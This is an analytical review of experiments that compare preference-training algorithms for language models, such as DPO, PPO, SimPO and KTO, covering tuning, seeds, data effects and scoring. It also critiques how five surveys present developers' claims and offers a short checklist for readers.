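In a dialogue experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained with PPO and with DPO on 170,000 preference comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. Iterative DPO narrowed the gap, with PPO's answers preferred 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%.

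The gap was much wider in programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by versions of Code Llama 34B. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, a model gets five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, which is harder, it writes 1,000 programs, checks them against the public tests and submits ten.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
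| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

In these code experiments, test cases supplied all the feedback. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, a setup later called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The results therefore support online training with a checker, but they provide little evidence that PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences would beat DPO.

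PPO also needed several changes to reach this result. The team's basic version, with a batch size of 64, solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the rate of the fine-tuned model it started from. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. Iterative DPO would have looked better than PPO if the team had tested only the basic version.

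Xu and colleagues' tables don't quite support the claim in their abstract that PPO surpassed other alignment methods "in all cases". At 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning solved 30.0% of the introductory problems and PPO solved 29.4%.

Ivison and colleagues, also in 2024, separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss. Later that year, the Tülu 3 team compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts, using a reward model trained once and not tuned. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO also used 14 times as much computing, taking about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team thought more tuning might improve PPO, but they used DPO for preferences and kept PPO for verifiable rewards.

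### Variants at their best and typical settings

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) object to the usual practice of comparing a carefully tuned new method with an old one at its default settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety data with DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. They tested the models on prompts from a different dataset, using a reward model to judge the answers.

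At their best settings, the three methods were nearly equal. The reward model scored SimPO's answers higher than DPO's in 51% of comparisons and lower in 48%, though SimPO's answers were 23% shorter on average. The difference was larger at worse settings. When each method used settings at the 75th percentile of its own results, DPO won only 44% of its comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the starting model.

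This suggests that SimPO and length-normalized DPO are safer choices for someone who can run only a few trials, but the result depends on the ranges searched. β ran from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fiftyfold range, but only from 1 to 2.5 for SimPO. A wider range is likely to include more bad settings and make a method look fragile. The search also covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky best result. Ahrabian and colleagues tested one base model, using roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

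The Tülu 3 paper reports an even stronger dependence on settings. It compares several methods on an early version of the model, which averaged 55.7 on the paper's tests before preference training. Only length-normalized DPO beat that score, and its six runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. The single run of ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and the two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9. Scores varied more across settings of length-normalized DPO than across the methods' best runs, and the method with the most runs scored highest.

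*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) tuned each method separately and found that DPO performed best. The experiments used Falcon2-11B, an open model, and preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. The chosen answer was a correct step in a worked solution, and the rejected one was the same step with its digits replaced at random. Accuracy on the GSM8K test was 58.9% for DPO, 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. The model had scored 55.4% after supervised fine-tuning, so only DPO and IPO improved on it.

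The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of a score near 58% is about 1.4 points. DPO's lead over KTO is probably real, but its lead over IPO could be due to chance. Lahlou and colleagues say their result agrees with an earlier comparison by Saeidi and colleagues, who also found DPO ahead of its variants. Li points out that Saeidi's team did not repeat its runs with different random seeds or correct for multiple comparisons.

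### Twenty variants with five seeds

Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, from March 2026, addresses both of these shortcomings. Li did about 240 training runs, all on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with the same code, data and learning rate. The training data and the main test both came from GSM8K.

One part of the study trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 losses, including DPO, using five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven losses scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, and eight scored lower, with SimPO last at 38.2%.

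Li compared 19 variants with DPO. Even if none were really better or worse than DPO, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result 62% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.26%. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO's p-value of 1.3% would have counted as significant without the correction.

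The finding is a useful check on claims of improvement, but it is not evidence that the losses are equally good. With the spread Li reports, ORPO would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting one-point differences, yet a difference of 4.1 points failed the test. Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point is also hard to defend, because the 20 averages span nearly 16 points and the gap between ORPO and DPO alone is four times the estimate.

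The five seeds may also have produced less variation than intended. After running the experiments, Li discovered that the training code had ignored the seed when it shuffled the data. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Li's table still shows a spread in accuracy for every variant, which is hard to explain if the runs were identical and the models always picked the most probable token.

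SimPO's poor score could result from its settings. Li says each variant used its published defaults but lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, which is DPO's default. Ahrabian and colleagues took their range of 1 to 2.5 from earlier papers, and SimPO's developers used values up to 10. Because β scales SimPO's rewards, a small value makes the margin much harder to reach. Li's margin of 0.5 requires the chosen answer's tokens to be about 1.3 times as likely on average as the rejected one's when β is 2, but about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. In practice, no pair gets near the larger ratio, so the loss gives well-ranked and badly ranked pairs almost equal weight.

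Lahlou's and Li's results on the same test also disagree about the four methods that both studies compared. Lahlou and colleagues ranked them DPO, IPO, ORPO, KTO, while Li ranked them ORPO, IPO, KTO, DPO. The two studies used different base models, preference pairs and tuning, so each ranking may hold only under its own study's conditions.

### Does the ranking reverse with model size?

Li claims that SimPO goes from worst at small model sizes to best at 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved at each size. The main score counts only answers in the required format, while the last column also accepts other formats.

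| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run | not run |

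SimPO leads at 7B only when scoring enforces the format rule. With flexible scoring, it falls to fourth of the five methods, 4 points behind DPO and less than a point ahead of supervised fine-tuning. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that SimPO is especially good at teaching the format. If so, a developer who wants correct answers would have no reason to prefer SimPO.

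The format rule distorts the 3B results even more. Before training, the 3B model gave the right number 62.9% of the time but put few of those answers in the required format, so its main score was 10.7%. Under flexible scoring, accuracy after training was 44.3% for supervised fine-tuning, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. By this measure, all three methods lowered accuracy by about 20 points, although supervised fine-tuning and DPO appear to improve it in the table.

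Li updated every weight in the smaller models, but at 7B the available hardware required low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. To separate the effects of size and LoRA, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference. Li calls this a two-by-two design, but it lacks full fine-tuning at 7B. The supervised model's tiny gain at 7B could also mean that the learning rate was too low for LoRA. Lahlou and colleagues used a learning rate 14 times higher for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, though with a different model.

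Another small experiment did find a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to recognize paraphrases. Full fine-tuning followed by DPO reached 90.05% accuracy, compared with 88.48% for LoRA followed by DPO. Adding DPO after full supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. They ran each setting once, and results from a model as small as GPT-2 are weak evidence about a 7B model.

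Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size comes from effectively one run per method. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%, so a single run of each method can't show which of two close methods is better.

Spangher and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2025, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs. Li objects that it used only one model size, so it could not detect whether the ranking of the algorithms changes with model size. The criticism is fair, but Li's own study does not establish that the ranking changes either.

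### Settings that do not transfer

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026) suggests another reason why rankings might change with model size. The researchers kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only its learning rate and β. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and scored them on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers.

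At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model should win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the supervised starting model by 176 points, while the worst settings did worse than no preference training.

The nine combinations that every model shared ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and also among the three larger models on chat benchmarks. But the small models' rankings correlated negatively with those of the large models (between −0.13 and −0.72). A setting chosen on a small model to save computing could therefore be one of the worst for a large one. Li's comparison used the same learning rate and β at every size, so a method's rank could change simply because its best values moved closer to the shared ones or further away.

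The best settings also depended on the data. Mahadik and colleagues chose the best combination of settings on one preference dataset and scored it on another, UltraFeedback, on a scale from 0 (the best combination) to 1 (the worst). The score was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1 at 8B and 14B, where the best combination on the first dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback.

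Developers often choose settings by the loss on held-out preference pairs, since measuring it takes little compute. In these experiments, that loss predicted benchmark performance poorly. Its rank correlation with the combined benchmark scores was only 0.14 across all model sizes, and at 0.6B the setting with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks. Short runs on the target model were more predictive. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

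Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting with a single seed, so some of the apparent changes in ranking may be noise. Their preferred β on the first dataset, 0.01, was the lowest value they tried, so the optimum may be lower. The study covers only DPO, but there is no obvious reason why its variants would be less sensitive, since each adds or changes a term whose strength someone has to choose.

### The effect of the preference data

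Changing the data can matter as much as changing the loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same two models with DPO on five public datasets, using the same training settings throughout. The table gives both models' average scores on 14 tests, and the Llama model's scores on two of those tests. One dataset is called ORPO, but the ORPO method was not used here.

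| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama, instruction following | Llama, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

TuluDPO had the best average for both models. The code dataset raised Llama's coding score by almost 13 points but lowered its instruction-following score, so which dataset is best depends on the mix of tests.

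The fixed settings make the comparison look fairer than it is, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings vary by dataset. The starting models may also have favored TuluDPO, because Djuhera and colleagues had fine-tuned both on supervised data from the Tülu 3 project. That project designed TuluDPO for use after this supervised fine-tuning and included answers from its own fine-tuned model in the dataset.

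Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model, which agreed with the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of the pairs in four of the datasets. They interpret the disagreements as evidence of noisy or arbitrary labels. But two people typically agree on 73% to 77% of such pairs, so the disagreements could reflect close calls or the reward model's mistakes. A mixture that they filtered using several quality measures is better evidence that the labels can be improved. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key benchmarks.

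When the developers of Tülu 3 expanded a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing up more answers to the same prompts, average performance hardly changed. Adding new prompts helped, and so did including answers from the model they were about to train. Changing the language model that labeled the pairs made little difference, with average scores ranging from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judges.

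Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect from data in their safety experiment. DPO on its own produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful, because those pairs showed which of two safe answers was more useful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes.

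### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to tune every method with the same number of trials and the same amount of computing, and choose the settings on prompts that aren't in the final test. Suppose all settings of two methods are equally good, and individual scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the average, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points above it. A method tried 24 times, like SimPO in the experiment by Ahrabian and colleagues, would therefore gain about 0.7 points over a method tried five times without being better.

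After choosing the settings, the researchers need to repeat the training with several seeds, check that the runs differ, and set a significance threshold that accounts for the number of methods. They also need more than one dataset and model size, and they should record correct answers separately from correct formatting.

Few teams have the compute to do all of this. Testing twenty losses with nine settings each, five seeds, three model sizes and two datasets would take 5,400 runs. A DPO run at 7B took Li six GPU-hours. At that rate, the runs would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for Li's whole study. Repeating only the best setting with several seeds would reduce the compute considerably, and short trial runs could eliminate the weakest settings.

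### Which differences survive

The effect of data has the strongest support, because it appears in separate experiments with different models and tests. In a direct comparison by Lahlou and colleagues, accuracy varied by 4.3 points across four losses on the same pairs, and by 7.9 points (51.4% to 59.3%) when they kept DPO and changed only how they made the rejected answers. The advantage of data over loss is less clear on general benchmarks. Average scores varied by 3.8 points across Djuhera's five datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, and by 3.4 points across the nine losses that Liu, Fang and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B. Neither team tuned separately for each dataset or loss.

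Model size clearly affects performance, though Li's estimate of about 50 points partly reflects whether the models used the required format. For a developer who has already chosen a model, size is not an alternative to a better training method. It remains uncertain whether model size changes which method is best.

Online training has an advantage when a program can check the answers. In Li's experiment at 1.5B, GRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO, and Xu's programming results also favor online training. But GRPO fell behind DPO at 0.5B, and Li ran no online method at 3B or 7B. Two other online methods scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, so generating fresh answers does not guarantee good results. The GRPO run also used more than eight times as much computing as DPO. The evidence for online training is weaker when rewards are learned from human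 preferences. PPO beat DPO in Xu's dialogue test but roughly matched it in the Tülu 3 comparison.

The evidence for an advantage from any particular loss is weakest. No variant in these experiments consistently beats DPO across models, datasets and settings, and the difference between good and bad settings of one loss is often larger than the difference between two well-tuned losses. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to tune DPO than to try several variants at their default settings. A new loss may still bring small improvements, and Li's study could have missed even a gain of 4 points.

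## Whether surveys separate evidence from claims

A survey can report that a method's developers found it better than DPO when GPT-4 judged the answers, or simply that the method is better than DPO. The shorter version omits who measured the gain and how. This matters because developers often run the only tests of their own methods, and controlled comparisons have found no variant that consistently beats DPO.

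### Five surveys, four questions

| Survey | Rule for choosing papers | Results in numbers | Conflicting results | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Four criteria | Some, such as labelers' agreement rates, from separate projects | Yes, for example on how to choose questions | None |
| Gao, Song and colleagues | None | None that compare algorithms; the main table lists formulas | One sentence on inconsistent rankings | None |
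| Xiao and colleagues | One sentence | A few isolated figures; the tables hold formulas and ratings in words | Yes, but not reconciled | None |
| Liu, Fang and colleagues | None | One table, with shared models and data but no repeated runs | Yes, for example on reference models | Nine methods on four starting models |
| Wang and colleagues, current edition | None in the introduction | Paper by paper, with different models and data | Yes, side by side without a verdict | None |

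Kaufmann and colleagues have the clearest rule for which methods to include in their survey. A method must learn a reward model from interactive feedback, and anyone can check whether it does. But their criteria concern only the kind of method, and none sets a standard of evidence, such as a test by someone other than the method's developers.

Xiao and colleagues cover work up to September 2025 and prioritize peer-reviewed papers and "preprints with high impact". They don't explain how they judged impact. If they went by citations, the rule probably favors papers that reported large gains.

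Gao, Song and colleagues say they chose the algorithms in their main table because the formulas fit on a single line, so the table is not a shortlist of the best methods.

Survey authors also review their own work. Wang and colleagues cite four methods that members of their team helped develop (PAFT, UFT, UNA and GIFT). Song led the development of ICDPO, a method for improving answers without further training, and the survey by Gao, Song and colleagues credits it with a "skillful formulation" and results comparable to fine-tuning. People who build methods often understand the literature best, so their surveys are still worth reading, but their involvement is a reason to check their praise of particular methods more carefully.

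Of the five surveys, only the one by Liu, Fang and colleagues includes its own experiments, so it is the only one that compares methods using the same starting model and training data. They call the experiments a "rigorous empirical analysis" but report one score per method on each test, without repeated runs or error estimates. They used a setup from SimPO's developers, which could have favored SimPO, but SimPO did not lead on any of the four starting models.

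Xiao and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO on six dimensions in a table of short ratings, each with one citation. They rate RLHF's training cost "High", citing the InstructGPT paper, and DPO's "Low", citing the original DPO paper. Neither rating comes from an experiment that ran both methods on the same machines. They also state, correctly, that RLHF keeps four models in memory, but they cite the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, whose experiments used simulated robots and Atari games and no learned reward model.

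### Where the warnings appear

All five teams cite some evidence that conflicts with simple claims of improvement, but it may not appear next to the claims it affects. Gao, Song and colleagues say only in their section on future research that variants of PPO and DPO may perform inconsistently across models and tasks. They cite Saeidi and colleagues' comparison and leave the question of which variant works best to later work. Liu, Fang and colleagues cite Zhang and Ranganath's finding that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily bring a higher win rate, but they do so in a passage on falling likelihoods, well before their own results.

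Gao, Song and colleagues list the main biases of language-model judges and add that these judges are weak at mathematics. On the preceding page, though, they describe AlpacaEval's win rate as based on pairs of answers "as judged by human evaluators", a few sentences after correctly saying that the judge is a GPT-4 model. A reader who remembered only the later sentence would give AlpacaEval results too much weight.

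Liu, Fang and colleagues discuss in detail how DPO makes answers longer and how various methods counter this. They treat length as a fault in the trained model, but their overview of benchmarks lists win rates as a standard measure without warning that longer answers can raise them, and their own results don't include answer lengths. They also list AI as the source of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while Xiao and colleagues put the same data among human-labeled sets. An AI wrote the answers and people chose between them, so both descriptions have a basis, but a reader interested in human preferences needs to know who made the choices.

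### DPO and PPO

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* presents DPO as able to match or exceed RLHF with PPO. Its main examples are experiments on film-review sentiment and Reddit summaries that DPO's developers ran themselves. A classifier scored the sentiment, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

DPO's developers also asked people to compare the two methods' summaries directly, which makes this better evidence than many later papers offer. But it covers a narrow set of tasks, and the team that trained PPO was proposing an alternative to it. The survey attributes DPO's wins to noise in PPO's estimates, and so treats them as a general property of the two methods. In later comparisons, better-tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming.

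Xiao and colleagues make a stronger claim on different grounds. They write that the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2 confirm that DPO costs less than PPO, is more stable and "achieves superior performance on key capabilities", but they don't give a score or say how either team tuned PPO. Elsewhere they describe offline DPO as "empirically inferior to online alignment methods" and recommend RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. They cite the same paper in one paragraph as support for DPO's good performance and in the next for its inferiority to online methods.

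These statements may be compatible. A company may get better results from DPO with the compute it is willing to use, while a team that tunes PPO for longer may do better with PPO. A reader would need the compute budgets, tests and settings to tell whether this explains the difference, and Xiao and colleagues report none of them.

### KTO and its abundant data

*Large Language Models: A Survey* (2024) describes KTO as easier to use than methods that need preference pairs, because the data it needs are more abundant. This description combines a claim about the supply of data with a claim about how well KTO learns from them.

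KTO's developers compared its performance with DPO's on public preference datasets whose pairs they had split into single answers. This is a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't test the methods on the data that make KTO attractive, such as votes from ordinary users.

The claim about supply rests on everyday experience and is plausible, since many companies record whether customers were satisfied and few ask them to compare two answers. But when Xiao and colleagues write that pairwise labeling is costly and hard to scale, they cite the KTO paper, whose authors had a reason to emphasize the problem.

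Xiao and colleagues' own list of datasets allows a rough check on whether KTO's data are abundant. Of the 35 training sets, 25 contain pairs, five contain ranked lists, four contain judgments of single answers, and one mixes single judgments and pairs. Single judgments are more plentiful when counted by row. One collection from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange has about 10.7 million rows of them, while all 25 pair datasets together have about 6.7 million rows. The list was compiled for readers interested in DPO, so it probably leaves out many sources of single judgments, and it doesn't include data that companies hold privately. Whether KTO's data are abundant therefore depends on whose data a developer can use.

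Gao, Song and colleagues add that KTO trains stably because it needs very few hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training). KTO does have few compared with PPO, but its loss has two weights to set besides β, while DPO's has only β.

### RRHF and PPO

RRHF uses a reward model to rank several answers to each prompt. It then trains the policy to give higher-ranked answers a higher average log-probability, and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes RRHF as comparable to PPO. That comparison comes from the RRHF paper itself, which used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured results with reward-model scores and human labels.

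The human labels are the more useful evidence. A policy trained on a reward model's rankings should do well when a similar reward model scores it, so a high score may show only that the policy learned to produce outputs the reward model ranks highly. Parity on one dataset of conversations is also weak evidence of parity on other tasks.

Experiments by Liu, Fang and colleagues provide a partial independent check. They did not include a model trained with PPO, so they can't test the claim directly, but RRHF trailed DPO on three of the four starting models. On the base version of Mistral 7B, RRHF lowered the score on the MATH benchmark from 9.2 to 1.7. RRHF may have improved conversation in ways these tests don't measure, but a reader told only that it is "on par with PPO" would have no reason to expect such a large drop in mathematics.

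### Every variant repairs a fault

Surveys of DPO usually introduce each variant by describing a problem and then the method that solves it. In their account of pairwise methods, for example, Gao, Song and colleagues write that DPO overfits its labels, so IPO limits the gap between the answers. DPO can lower the probability of good answers, so DPO-positive adds a penalty to prevent this. Preference training needs a separate stage after supervised fine-tuning, so ORPO combines the two, and SimPO removes the reference model.

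Presenting each method as the answer to a known weakness in an earlier one is a good way to explain what the method does, but it also makes the literature read like a series of improvements. That reading can be wrong in three ways.

The evidence for a fault often comes from the team proposing the fix. IPO's developers identified the overfitting that IPO addresses, and KTO's developers are a standard source on the cost of pairs. This is normal, since a paper that proposes a change has to explain why it is needed, but nobody else may have checked how often the fault occurs or how much damage it does. The drop in the probability of good answers is better established, because Gao, Song and colleagues cite two other teams that observed it.

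Some of the improvements that surveys describe also conflict with each other. Gao, Song and colleagues describe f-DPO, whose developers wanted to move away from reverse KL, and then EXO, whose developers wanted to return to it. Xiao and colleagues explain that a fixed reference model takes up memory and may not stop the policy from drifting to unfamiliar answers. They then describe methods that drop the reference model, and a study that found its constraint necessary to prevent severe degeneration.

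Fixing a fault doesn't necessarily make a method better overall. Liu, Fang and colleagues' results allow a simple test, because six of their methods (IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO, R-DPO and contrastive preference optimization) change something about DPO that its critics consider a weakness. The table shows how many of the six had a higher average score than DPO on each starting model.

| Starting model | Scored above DPO | Tied with DPO | Scored below DPO |
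|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 13 |

If each repair brought a general improvement, most of the 24 results should be above DPO's, but only nine are. This test is crude, because many of the gaps are small enough to be chance and the benchmarks don't measure answer length, which R-DPO is meant to control. A method can do its job well and still score lower on these benchmarks, so "repairs a fault in DPO" and "improves on DPO" should be separate claims.

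The account of length-normalized DPO shows how easily evidence and claims can be confused. Liu, Fang and colleagues write that its developers, Ahrabian and colleagues, demonstrated that the method "enhances response quality while mitigating verbosity". But Ahrabian and colleagues mainly found that the method is less sensitive to poor settings, which doesn't mean that it gives better answers.

### In defense of descriptive surveys

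These surveys are useful even without a judgment on each method, and one could argue that they were never meant to rank methods. Gao, Song and colleagues wanted to show how algorithms relate to one another. Wang and colleagues' common notation lets a developer see that two methods with very different names differ only in how they normalize a reward, before running any experiments to compare them.

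Gao, Song and colleagues also had little comparable data to report in 2024, because few studies had trained several methods under the same conditions. A table of win rates copied from the original papers would have wrongly suggested a ranking, so a table of formulas is less misleading. Most survey authors could not have afforded the computing to produce the missing data themselves.

Strict standards would also make surveys less complete because the field moves quickly. If Wang and colleagues had waited for independent tests of every method in their current edition, they would have had to leave out much of what developers were already using. Limiting a survey to peer-reviewed papers would not ensure independent testing, since reviewers seldom repeat expensive training runs.

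These are good reasons for a survey not to contain a ranking, but they don't justify stating a developer's result as a general fact. Adding "according to its developers" or "with GPT-4 as the judge" takes a few words and no compute. Kaufmann and colleagues are similarly careful about whether RLHF can help align AI systems with human goals. They argue that it can, but they also say that its effectiveness is debated, list ways it might fail, and refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the criticism.

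### What a reader can check in ten minutes

A reader doesn't need to repeat any experiments to find out how much weight a survey's claim can bear. Most of the useful checks only need a search function and the paper that the survey cites:

1. Find a sentence that calls one method better than another and look up its citation. If the cited paper introduced the winning method, the claim is a developer's report until someone else confirms it.
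2. Search the cited paper for "seed", "GPT-4" and "length". This usually shows whether the team repeated its runs, who judged the answers and whether the new model simply wrote more.
3. Check what the competing method was and how the team tuned it. A search for "hyperparameter" often leads to a table of settings in an appendix, and a long list of trials for one method and a single default for the other is a warning sign.
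4. Compare one sentence about the results with the table it describes. Liu, Fang and colleagues' statement about ORPO's averages fails this check in under a minute.
5. Search the survey for the losing method as well. Authors often discuss its strengths in a different chapter.
6. Look for the survey authors' names in their own reference list.

Two of these checks change how a reader should use Xiao and colleagues' claim about Llama 3 and Qwen2. The paragraph that makes the claim gives no score, and searching the survey for "online" leads to their statement that offline DPO does worse than online methods. A developer could still take the claim as a reason to try DPO first, but not as evidence that PPO would have done worse on the same task.
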